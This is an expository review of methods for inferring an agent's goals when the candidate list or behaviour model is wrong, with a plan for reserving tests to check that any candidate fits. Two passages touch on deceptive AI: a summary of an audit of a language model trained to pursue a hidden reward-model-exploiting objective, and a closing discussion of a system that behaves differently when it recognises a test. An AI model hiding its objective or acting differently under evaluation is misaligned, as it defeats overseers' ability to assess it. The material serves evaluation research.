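The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better options. If one option has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the person picks the better one with probability 0.5 when β = 0, 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.95 when β = 3. The predictions of 0.9 for tests A and B in the running example correspond to β = 2.2.

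Most methods fix β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate it together with the goal. The estimate of β will be high if the person's goal is on the list, because their behaviour should look close to optimal for that goal, but low for every candidate if the goal is missing, because the behaviour should then look far from optimal under all of them. When every estimate is low, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore what the person did. Ignoring the behaviour needs no extra rule, because at β = 0 every candidate gives all options the same probability and the posterior stays equal to the prior.

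Whether a value of β is low depends on the units of reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare only candidates whose weights have the same overall length. They suggest using a few simulated examples to choose the value of β below which the robot should treat the goal as missing.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

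In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's candidate goals were 19 combinations of three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from the laptop. It considered nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right goal with a high β. The estimate of β was about 100 for one good demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people were asked instead to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not among the candidate goals, the posterior spread almost evenly over the candidates at the lowest values of β, as it should when no candidate fits.

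The method failed when the missing concern happened to coincide with a listed one. With the person in a different position, some of the paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. The robot then inferred "stay away from the laptop" with a high β. Other people took paths that ignored the laptop, and those gave a low β under every candidate. Taking all 12 demonstrations together, β was low, though the laptop goal was slightly ahead.

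The opposite error also occurred when people demonstrated "stay close to the table", which was on the list. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once, but people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and didn't clearly identify the goal, though all 12 together did.

Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to people who push the arm while it is moving. They estimate β by comparing the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

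β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the person gives to effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone who wants the cup upright may also lower it a little by accident, but a much smaller push would have been enough for that, so β is low.

In recorded pushes from another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the person was correcting a feature on the robot's list (p = 0.0017). A further study with 12 participants compared a robot that learned fully from every push with one that learned less when β was low. When people corrected a feature missing from the list, the second robot's path ended up significantly closer to the desired one. When the feature was on the list, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the second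 robot, but they didn't rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a low β keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't help it learn what the person cares about.

### Clumsy, or after something else?

A low β can mean that the true goal is not among the candidates, but it can also mean that the agent is clumsy or that the noisily rational model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. They add that a large and flexible set of candidates makes the problem worse, because some candidate will nearly always explain a single demonstration fairly well.

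The running example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the experimenter estimates β instead of fixing it at 2.2, and gets typical results from tests A and B. These are the best estimates:

| Results | β under "coin" | β under "right end" |
|---|---|---|
| A: seven rights in ten | 0 | 0.85 |
| B: one right in five | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 0.13 |

After test A alone, the agent looks like it wants to reach the right end but isn't very good at it. If the experimenter starts with equal priors and treats every success rate from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior for "right end" is 0.89 instead of 0.9998. That is more sensible, but it rises to 0.99997 after 70 rights in 100 runs. "Right end" now fits the results of A perfectly, as it did when the experimenter assumed more noise.

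Test B does lower the estimate of β under both candidates, but estimating β doesn't give the experimenter a reason to run it. Even if the experimenter maximises the expected information gain (EIG) about the goal and β together, A always scores at least as high as B, for the same reason as when "none of these" predicts 0.5 on every test.

More runs of B can separate clumsiness from a missing goal, because clumsiness makes behaviour less predictable, whereas a missing goal can make it consistently different from what every candidate predicts. Since β can't be negative, a clumsy agent pursuing either candidate would go right at least half the time on B. The texture agent goes right only 20% of the time. If it goes right once in five runs, that is enough to reject the prediction of 0.9, but an agent moving at random would go right at most once in five runs 19% of the time. Four times in 20 runs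 would be much stronger evidence, because a random agent would go right four or fewer times only 0.6% of the time.

Repeating a question also helps, because it measures noise without assuming any goal, as in statistical tests for lack of fit. In a study of who should receive a donated kidney, Boestler and colleagues repeated six questions in every session. On some of these, people departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time. If the candidate values mispredict such answers much more often than that, inconsistency alone can't explain the excess.

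### Wrong about the options

An observer can also misread behaviour if it is wrong about what the agent could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packets and high prices.

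The researchers simulated this in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal square. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of routes, and the robot interpreted the choice as if the person had picked from a different set. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The table gives the average regret over 24 cases of each kind.

| Was the best route available to the person? | Robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Mean regret |
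|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret. The average regret is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely. Assuming the wrong set can even help, by making the robot more confident in a belief that happens to be right.

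The last row is much worse because of a few extreme cases. The maximum regret was 24.7, but the median was zero, as it was for every kind of error. In one example, all the person's real options were bad, and they chose the least bad one. The robot assumed the choices were that route and several better ones, so it inferred from the person's apparent choice of the worst route that they wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava.

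All these simulations gave the true reward some prior probability, so a robot can infer the opposite of the truth even when the right goal is on its list. Estimating β probably wouldn't reveal this mistake. The chosen route is the best one in the assumed set for someone who likes lava, so that wrong goal would get a high β. An experimenter could make the same mistake by assuming that an agent ignored the coin when in fact it couldn't make the jump.

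Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely, but it doesn't protect completely. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person also considered a route that avoided the lava by not going to the goal. The regret was still 0.67, even though the robot's set of options was larger than the person's.

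### How much error the inference tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines more generally which errors in the model of behaviour are harmless. If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, no error is harmless. The noisily rational model is robust to many kinds of error, in the sense that the inferred reward still makes the right behaviour optimal. The maximum causal entropy model, which assumes that the agent values some randomness in its actions as well as reward, is somewhere in between.

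A stricter standard requires the inferred reward to correctly rank all possible ways of behaving, including the bad ones. Under this standard, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that only the weight on randomness can safely be wrong in the causal entropy model. The result is similar for the noisily rational model, where β is the parameter that can safely be wrong.

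A wrong β is harmless here because these theorems allow any reward function, so the inferred rewards can all grow or shrink to compensate. In the earlier example, the predictions of "coin" and "right end" were fixed, so an error in β could change which of them won. That is why overestimating competence made "coin" lose on both tests A and C.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that even a very mildly misspecified model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that large errors are common. But an experimenter can't assume that a nearly correct model of behaviour will yield a nearly correct goal.

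### Active questions about moral preferences

None of these studies chose its observations adaptively. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), a learner adaptively chooses which questions to ask simulated people, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. The learner models each patient's score as a weighted sum of features, such as years waiting and number of dependents. It then predicts the simulated person's answers to 1,000 new questions.

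They compared random questions with two active methods. One chooses the question with the highest EIG under a flexible statistical model, and the other chooses the question closest to the boundary between the two answers. The simulated people departed from the learner's model in three ways:

- They used features that the learner couldn't see.
- They gave a feature a weight that depended on another feature, for example by caring more about dependents if the patient was young.
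- They followed a short series of if–then rules instead of adding up a score.

With only a few interactions between features, both active methods gave more accurate predictions than random questions after 30 answers. Accuracy fell when there were more interactions. It also fell as more features were missing, and the gap between active and random questions shrank. For people who followed if–then rules, the EIG method was marginally better than random questions when there were many features, but when there were few, both active methods were about as good as random questions or worse.

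The EIG method kept its advantage even when the answers were very noisy, but lost it in most cases when the person's underlying weights varied from one question to the next. So an experimenter who mistakes a missing goal for noisy answers may also expect too much from adaptive testing.

Here, unlike in the simulations by Sloman and colleagues, active questions mostly lost their advantage over random ones but did not become much worse. The type of misfit may explain the difference. If the features varied independently, leaving one out would mainly make the answers look noisier, without systematically distorting the weights of the others. Leaving out a feature is more harmful in the running example, because the texture always accompanied the coin and the right end in training. Keswani and colleagues measured only how well the learner predicted and recovered the weights, not whether it could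 have detected that something was missing.

### Why one question at a time hides the problem

Reward learning has a version of the algorithm that asks only about disputed cases. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask people to compare pairs of robot movements, choosing only pairs on which the remaining reward functions disagree. Their upper bound on the number of answers needed again assumes that the initial set contains the true reward function.

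Suppose the learner asks questions one at a time, and each question divides the remaining candidates. At least one candidate will always survive, whatever the person wants, because every possible answer fits at least one of them. In a batch of questions, each may divide the candidates even though no single candidate fits all the answers. If no candidate remains, either the true reward function is not among the candidates or some of the answers are wrong.

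However, Xie and colleagues let candidates disagree with a certain number of answers in each batch, because otherwise a single wrong answer would permanently remove the true reward function. This tolerance also makes it harder to notice when every candidate is wrong.

More flexible reward models bring a similar difficulty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes it practical to choose questions by EIG when the reward function is a neural network, by tracking uncertainty along a few directions in the network's parameters. A network can represent many more goals than a short list can, so the true goal is more likely to be close to something in the set. But a more flexible set also needs more varied data before its failures become visible, as Bobu and colleagues point out. EIG favors data that separate the networks still under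 consideration.

### Using a diagnosis to choose questions

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use signs of a problem in earlier data to choose the next questions. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may pay close attention to a laptop but forget about their own distance from the cup. The robot sorts the features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about those the person taught well, discards what it learned about those they taught poorly, and assumes that those irrelevant to the task have weights close to zero.

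The robot still chooses questions by EIG, but it now asks about the poorly taught features because most of its uncertainty concerns them. In simulations, this increased the reward by an average of 13% over the standard method after five questions and 11% after ten. The largest improvement was 31%, after four questions in one of the 20 set-ups.

In a study with 12 participants, both the new starting beliefs and an explanation of which feature to focus on significantly improved the result. The researchers gave the robot the correct division of features, so the study doesn't show how well people would do after a wrong diagnosis. In the simulations, focusing on one feature for too long was also harmful, because the answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others.

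This approach could lead an experimenter to test B if the texture is on the list of features. The training levels never separated the texture from the coin, so they give no reliable information about its weight. An experimenter who allowed for a large weight would find B informative. But Merker and colleagues use a language model to identify irrelevant features, and it might well label a wall texture irrelevant in a game about collecting coins. The method would then give the texture little weight, which is wrong here. If the texture isn't on the list at all, the diagnosis can't identify it.

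### Auditing language models for hidden objectives

People who audit language models often start without a list of goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers first taught the model about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of those errors. The model then exploited other errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

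None of the four teams knew the objective or how the researchers had trained the model, but three found the objective. Those three searched the training data, tried to provoke behaviour that would reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team had no access to the weights or training data and could only prompt the model.

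So auditors can find a goal that nobody gave them as a candidate. But the successful teams had information that an experimenter who only watches behaviour lacks. The training data included documents describing the errors the model exploited, which may have made the objective easier to find than one that arose by accident. With only four teams, it's also hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

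A model with a planted objective would be a good direct test of adaptive goal inference. Researchers could leave the planted goal off a list of plausible candidates, choose prompts by EIG, and record how much posterior probability a wrong goal receives and whether β or another measure of misfit shows that no candidate fits. They could then repeat the test with the planted goal on the list to see how often the same measure gives a false alarm.

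None of the studies described here chose tests adaptively to distinguish between listed goals while also checking whether any of those goals fit. Bobu and colleagues measured misfit but didn't choose the demonstrations adaptively. Keswani and colleagues chose questions adaptively with features missing, but didn't try to detect the misfit. The teams in the audit weren't choosing among listed goals.

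## Dividing a test budget between estimation and criticism

An experimenter with a limited number of tests can use them to find out which candidate goal fits best (estimation) or whether any candidate fits at all (criticism). An experimenter who chooses tests by expected information gain (EIG) uses them all for estimation. The simplest way to prevent this is to set aside some tests for criticism before seeing any results.

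### Box's loop

George Box had worked with Draper on experimental designs for cases where the fitted polynomial is wrong. In 1976 he described science as a process in which a scientist repeatedly proposes a model, fits it, looks for ways the data contradict it, and revises it. Box assumed that every model is wrong, so the scientist's job is to find the errors that matter. David Blei's 2014 review *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* calls this process Box's loop.

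In 1980 Box gave estimation and criticism a formula each. For a model M with unknowns θ and data y,

p(y, θ | M) = p(θ | y, M) × p(y | M)

Box used the posterior factor, p(θ | y, M), for estimation. He used the other factor, p(y | M), which is the probability that the model gave to the data in advance, for criticism. Bayes' rule divides p(y | M) out of the posterior.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the model. The experimenter picks a statistic T, such as the number of times the agent went right, and computes it for the real data and for many simulated data sets. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as extreme as in the real data.

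A prior predictive check, which Box proposed, simulates results from the model before it is updated on the data. For ten runs of test A, both "coin" and "right end" predict that the agent will nearly always go the same way. The probability that neither direction comes up more than seven times is 0.07, so seven rights and three lefts are mildly surprising.

In a posterior predictive check, the experimenter fits the model to the data and then simulates from the fitted model. This is useful when the prior is vague, but it uses the same results to fit the model and to test it. Suppose that "right end" has an unknown success rate, the same in tests A and B, and that every rate from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely at first. The agent goes right in seven of ten runs of A and in one of five runs of B. If the experimenter estimates the rate from A alone, the p-value for going right at most once in B is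 0.049. If they estimate it from all 15 runs, the p-value is 0.093, because the poor results in B lower the estimated rate, which makes those results less surprising.

Tests reserved in advance avoid this problem. The experimenter fits the candidates to the other results, then writes down a prediction for each reserved test before running it.

The statistic also has to suit the model. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. The variance-to-mean ratio is therefore a good statistic for checking the model, whereas the mean alone would probably look fine even if that assumption were false.

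### Whether criticism can be Bayesian

A strict Bayesian can object that no result refutes a model by itself, so the experimenter should reject a model only in favour of a better one. On this view, an experimenter who doubts the candidates should add more, including "none of these", and keep using Bayes' rule.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued against this in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013). They regard Bayesian updating as a way to work out what a model implies. Checking the model is, in their view, a separate step that Bayesian theories of confirmation leave out. A scientist can therefore reject every model on the list without having a replacement.

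Other statisticians accept the need for checks but dislike posterior predictive p-values. If a model is true, 5% of ordinary p-values should fall below 0.05. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5, so fewer than 5% fall below 0.05, and the check misses real misfit. In 2000, Bayarri and Berger proposed alternatives that remove the information in the test statistic before fitting the model. Gelman replies that these checks are mainly meant to show where a model fails, which doesn't require a calibrated error rate.

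For goal inference, Gelman and Shalizi seem to be right that criticism needs a separate step. A "none of these" candidate can partly replace that step, but only if the experimenter makes up predictions for the candidate. The dispute about p-values matters less, because an experimenter who can run new tests on the system doesn't need to reuse old results.

### A plan for goal tests

The plan below draws on these ideas and the evidence on adaptive testing. Nobody appears to have tried it on a trained system. It most resembles the recommendations of Sloman and colleagues, who advise users of adaptive designs to test for misspecification, add exploratory trials, and reserve resources for several experiments so that they can inspect the results and respecify the model between them.

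The experimenter divides the budget into three parts:

- **Discrimination.** EIG chooses these tests, which separate the candidates.
- **Random draws.** These come from the target distribution. Before running each one, the experimenter records what every candidate predicts and which results would count as a failure.
- **Shared predictions.** These tests change something that no candidate mentions, such as the wall texture, so all the candidates agree about them.

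Writing the predictions down first matters because a failed prediction is easy to explain away. After seeing the agent turn left on test B, someone could decide that it wants to reach the right end but occasionally makes mistakes.

The discrimination tests can't replace the other two parts, because no statistic computed from runs of A can show what happens on B. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the way an experimenter gathers data also affects later attempts to check the model.

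If the experimenter guesses the right feature, testing shared predictions takes far fewer runs than random draws, since five runs of B would probably expose the error. Random draws are useful because they can expose errors involving features that nobody thought of.

### How many random draws

If a kind of situation makes up a fraction f of the target distribution, the chance that n random draws include at least one is

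1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the experimenter needs 29 draws if f is 10%, 59 if it is 5% and 299 if it is 1%.

A noisy system can do something unusual by chance, so a single run in a situation where the candidates are wrong is not enough to reveal the misfit. Suppose the candidates predict "right" with probability 0.9 in every situation, and this is correct except in one kind of situation, where the true probability is 0.2, as on test B. If the experimenter runs each situation five times and counts two or fewer rights as a misfit, a situation where the candidates are correct gives a false alarm 0.9% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 22% over 29 situations and 92% over 299, so the experimenter needs a stricter cut-off and more runs. The cut-offs and numbers of runs in the table keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% and give at least a 90% chance of recognising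 the misfit in a situation where it occurs.

| Share of the target | Situations to draw | Runs in each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 | 174 |
| 5% | 59 | 8 | 472 |
| 1% | 299 | 9 | 2,691 |

The overall chance of finding the misfit is about 94% in each row.

An experimenter could instead run each situation once, draw more situations, and check only the total number of rights. With 174 runs, about 10% of them unusual, this check finds the misfit about 85% of the time, which is nearly as good. With 2,691 runs, about 1% of them unusual, it finds the misfit only about a third of the time, because the 27 or so unusual runs hardly change the total. The total also doesn't show where the misfit is.

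These numbers suggest that criticism should often get most of the budget. With 250 runs, an experimenter could use 174 for random draws and 25 for changing five features in turn, leaving about 50 for discrimination. That is plenty in the running example, where test A takes about six runs on average to bring one candidate to 0.99.

### A fixed share or a rising one

The experimenter could give criticism the same share of tests throughout, or increase its share as the posterior sharpens and discrimination tests become less useful. Suppose there are 100 tests, not counting the repeat runs. A fixed share of 20% gives 20 random draws. A rising share might start at 10% and rise to 50% once a candidate's posterior probability reaches 0.99. In the running example this usually happens early, so the experimenter gets about 47 random draws. The chance of meeting a kind of situation that makes up 5%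 of the target is 64% with the fixed share and 91% with the rising one.

But if the share of tests for criticism depends on the posterior, it may never rise. For example, if no available test can separate two candidates, both stay at a posterior probability of 0.5. It would be better to raise the share when the highest available EIG becomes small, which happens both when one candidate dominates and when the tests can't separate the candidates. A compound score of EIG and misfit does this automatically.

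It can also make sense to test early whether any candidate is right, because telling two false candidates apart does little to identify the true goal. A sensible compromise is to start with a small block of these criticism tests, reserve a fixed minimum share of the remaining budget for them, and raise that share when further tests to tell the candidates apart would add little information.

### After a failed check

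The experimenter should first repeat the failed test with fresh runs, in case the failure was a false alarm. If the test fails again, the posterior still ranks the old candidates but is no longer a reason to believe any of them.

Someone then has to propose new candidates and write down what each one predicts for new tests, since the results that suggested a candidate can't also confirm it. Each round of criticism therefore needs its own reserved tests. An experimenter who uses all 174 runs on the first set of candidates will have none left to check the second.

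Repeated checking also produces false alarms. If an adequate set of candidates goes through ten checks at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. A simple correction is to halve the level each time, to 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. The five-run check of B is strict enough for the first two rounds, but the third would need a sixth run.

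With enough runs, even a useful approximation will fail a test, as it does when compared with "none of these". The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand how large an error matters, for example a difference of more than 0.1 between the predicted and true rates, and test for an error at least that large.

### Automating the loop

Thinking of new candidates and new statistics takes human effort, so researchers have tried using language models to do this. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024), Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman had a language model write statistical models as short programs, which software then fitted to the data. The language model also criticised the fitted programs and used the criticism to write better ones.

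CriticAL automates the criticism more carefully by using a language model to propose tests but not to judge whether a misfit is real. The language model reads a description of the data and the program for the model being criticized, then writes test statistics as Python functions. Ordinary software computes a p-value for each statistic and corrects for the number of statistics.

Li and colleagues first tried this on artificial data about radon in houses, using a starting model that left out which floor each measurement came from. Of 20 criticisms, five were significant, and four of those identified this omission. A language model that only compared predictions with data tended to recommend adding every available feature, including two that the researchers had made up as distractions. In a larger simulation with 24 statistics per data set, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen significance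 level.

Li and colleagues then applied CriticAL to 36 pairs of a real data set and an expert-written model. A language model revised the models in response to the criticisms, and the revised model predicted better than the original by more than one standard error in 94% of comparisons and by more than two in 82%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they describe the best of several revisions, scored by cross-validation on the same data that had prompted the criticisms.

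CriticAL works with existing data. In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) test whether a language model can also choose the experiments. Their benchmark has ten simulated environments, from animal growth to moral judgments, and the model can run up to ten experiments in each. They compared GPT-4o alone with Box's Apprentice, a version that also writes and fits statistical programs. The table gives the prediction errors when the model knew what each environment represented. Always guessing the average would give an error of zero, and lower is better.

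| Prediction | GPT-4o, no experiments | GPT-4o, ten experiments | Apprentice, ten experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a disease | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.02 |
| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | 0.04 |
| Students' test answers | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Choices between rewards now and later | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Signal strength at a location | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.45 |

Experiments helped in the first three rows but not in the last two, though some of the errors varied a lot over the five repetitions. The Apprentice did not beat plain GPT-4o in any of the eight environments where both ran with this background knowledge. Gandhi and colleagues found that it preferred models that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships. GPT-4o did too little to criticize its own models. It sometimes made a strong assumption, for example that a signal faded symmetrically around the origin,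 and kept that assumption after further experiments.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and later results are better. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that chooses experiments by how much its candidate models disagree. It predicts each experiment's result before running it. If the error is too large, a language model proposes new candidates, and conventional software fits them and computes their probabilities. On five BoxingGym environments, the system matched or outperformed Murphy's own version of Box's Apprentice with the same language model.

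Murphy also tested it on simulated chemical reactions, where the task was to find the formula for the reaction rate. In one run, failed checks after 6 and 15 experiments led to new candidates, and one from the second round sharply reduced the error. But the system can still settle on a wrong formula. In another case, the true rate kept rising with concentration, but after 15 experiments the system's leading formula had the rate leveling off. That formula's error was 0.115, compared with 0.018 for a rival method.

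Murphy acknowledges that the system reuses data. The first prediction of each experiment is a fair test, but the system later judges new candidates partly on results it has already fitted. The language model can also choose a candidate's parameter ranges after seeing the data, which inflates the evidence for that candidate. For example, if an agent goes right in 70 of 100 runs, a candidate that allows any probability of going right from 0.65 to 0.75 gets about seven times as much support as one that allows any probability from 0 to 1, even if someone chose the narrow range because of those runs. Murphy suggests fixing the ranges beforehand or judging new ones only on later data.

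For goal inference, the larger problem is that Murphy's system checks its predictions only on experiments chosen because the candidates disagree about the result. In the running example, it would check "right end" on test A, and would run test B only if the language model happened to propose a candidate that made a different prediction there. Adding randomly drawn tests and tests of predictions the candidates share would fix this with little extra programming.

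### What criticism can miss

Random draws can reveal only the kinds of situation that the experimenter's generator produces, and even then the statistic can hide the misfit. Suppose a candidate predicts that the agent will go right 60% of the time in every level, but the agent actually goes right 80% of the time in the two-thirds of levels that have the texture and 20% of the time in the rest. Its overall rate is still 60%, so the total number of rights matches the prediction. Many of CriticAL's most useful statistics avoid this problem by comparing subsets of the data. In the radon data, it could compare basements with first floors only because there was a column for the floor. An experimenter should therefore record as many features of each level as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant.

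A failed check also doesn't usually show whether the competence model or the goal is wrong. Murphy gives an example in which simulated nerve cells are tested for an extra electrical current. When the analysis ignored large random variation inside the cell, it gave high confidence to the wrong answer, even though the right one was among the candidates. After a failed check, it is therefore worth revising the assumptions about noise and competence as well as the goals.

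A more serious difficulty arises if the system behaves differently when tested. Being a test is then, like the texture, a feature of every situation the experimenter has tried. Discrimination tests would identify the candidate that best describes the system's behaviour under testing, and the results of the random draws would be consistent with that candidate. The experimenter can't simply remove this feature, as they could the texture, because any situation they set up is a test.

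Experimenters can try to make tests hard to recognise. Suppose the system recognises nine tests in ten and then behaves as the leading candidate predicts. A kind of misfit that makes up 10% of the target would show up in only 1% of the draws, so the experimenter would need 299 draws instead of 29. If the system recognises every test, no number of draws is enough. The experimenter could also write down predictions for ordinary use and compare them with records of the system's behaviour there. This removes the difference between testing and use if the system can't tell that anyone will check the records, but a wrong goal may already have caused harm by the time someone checks them.
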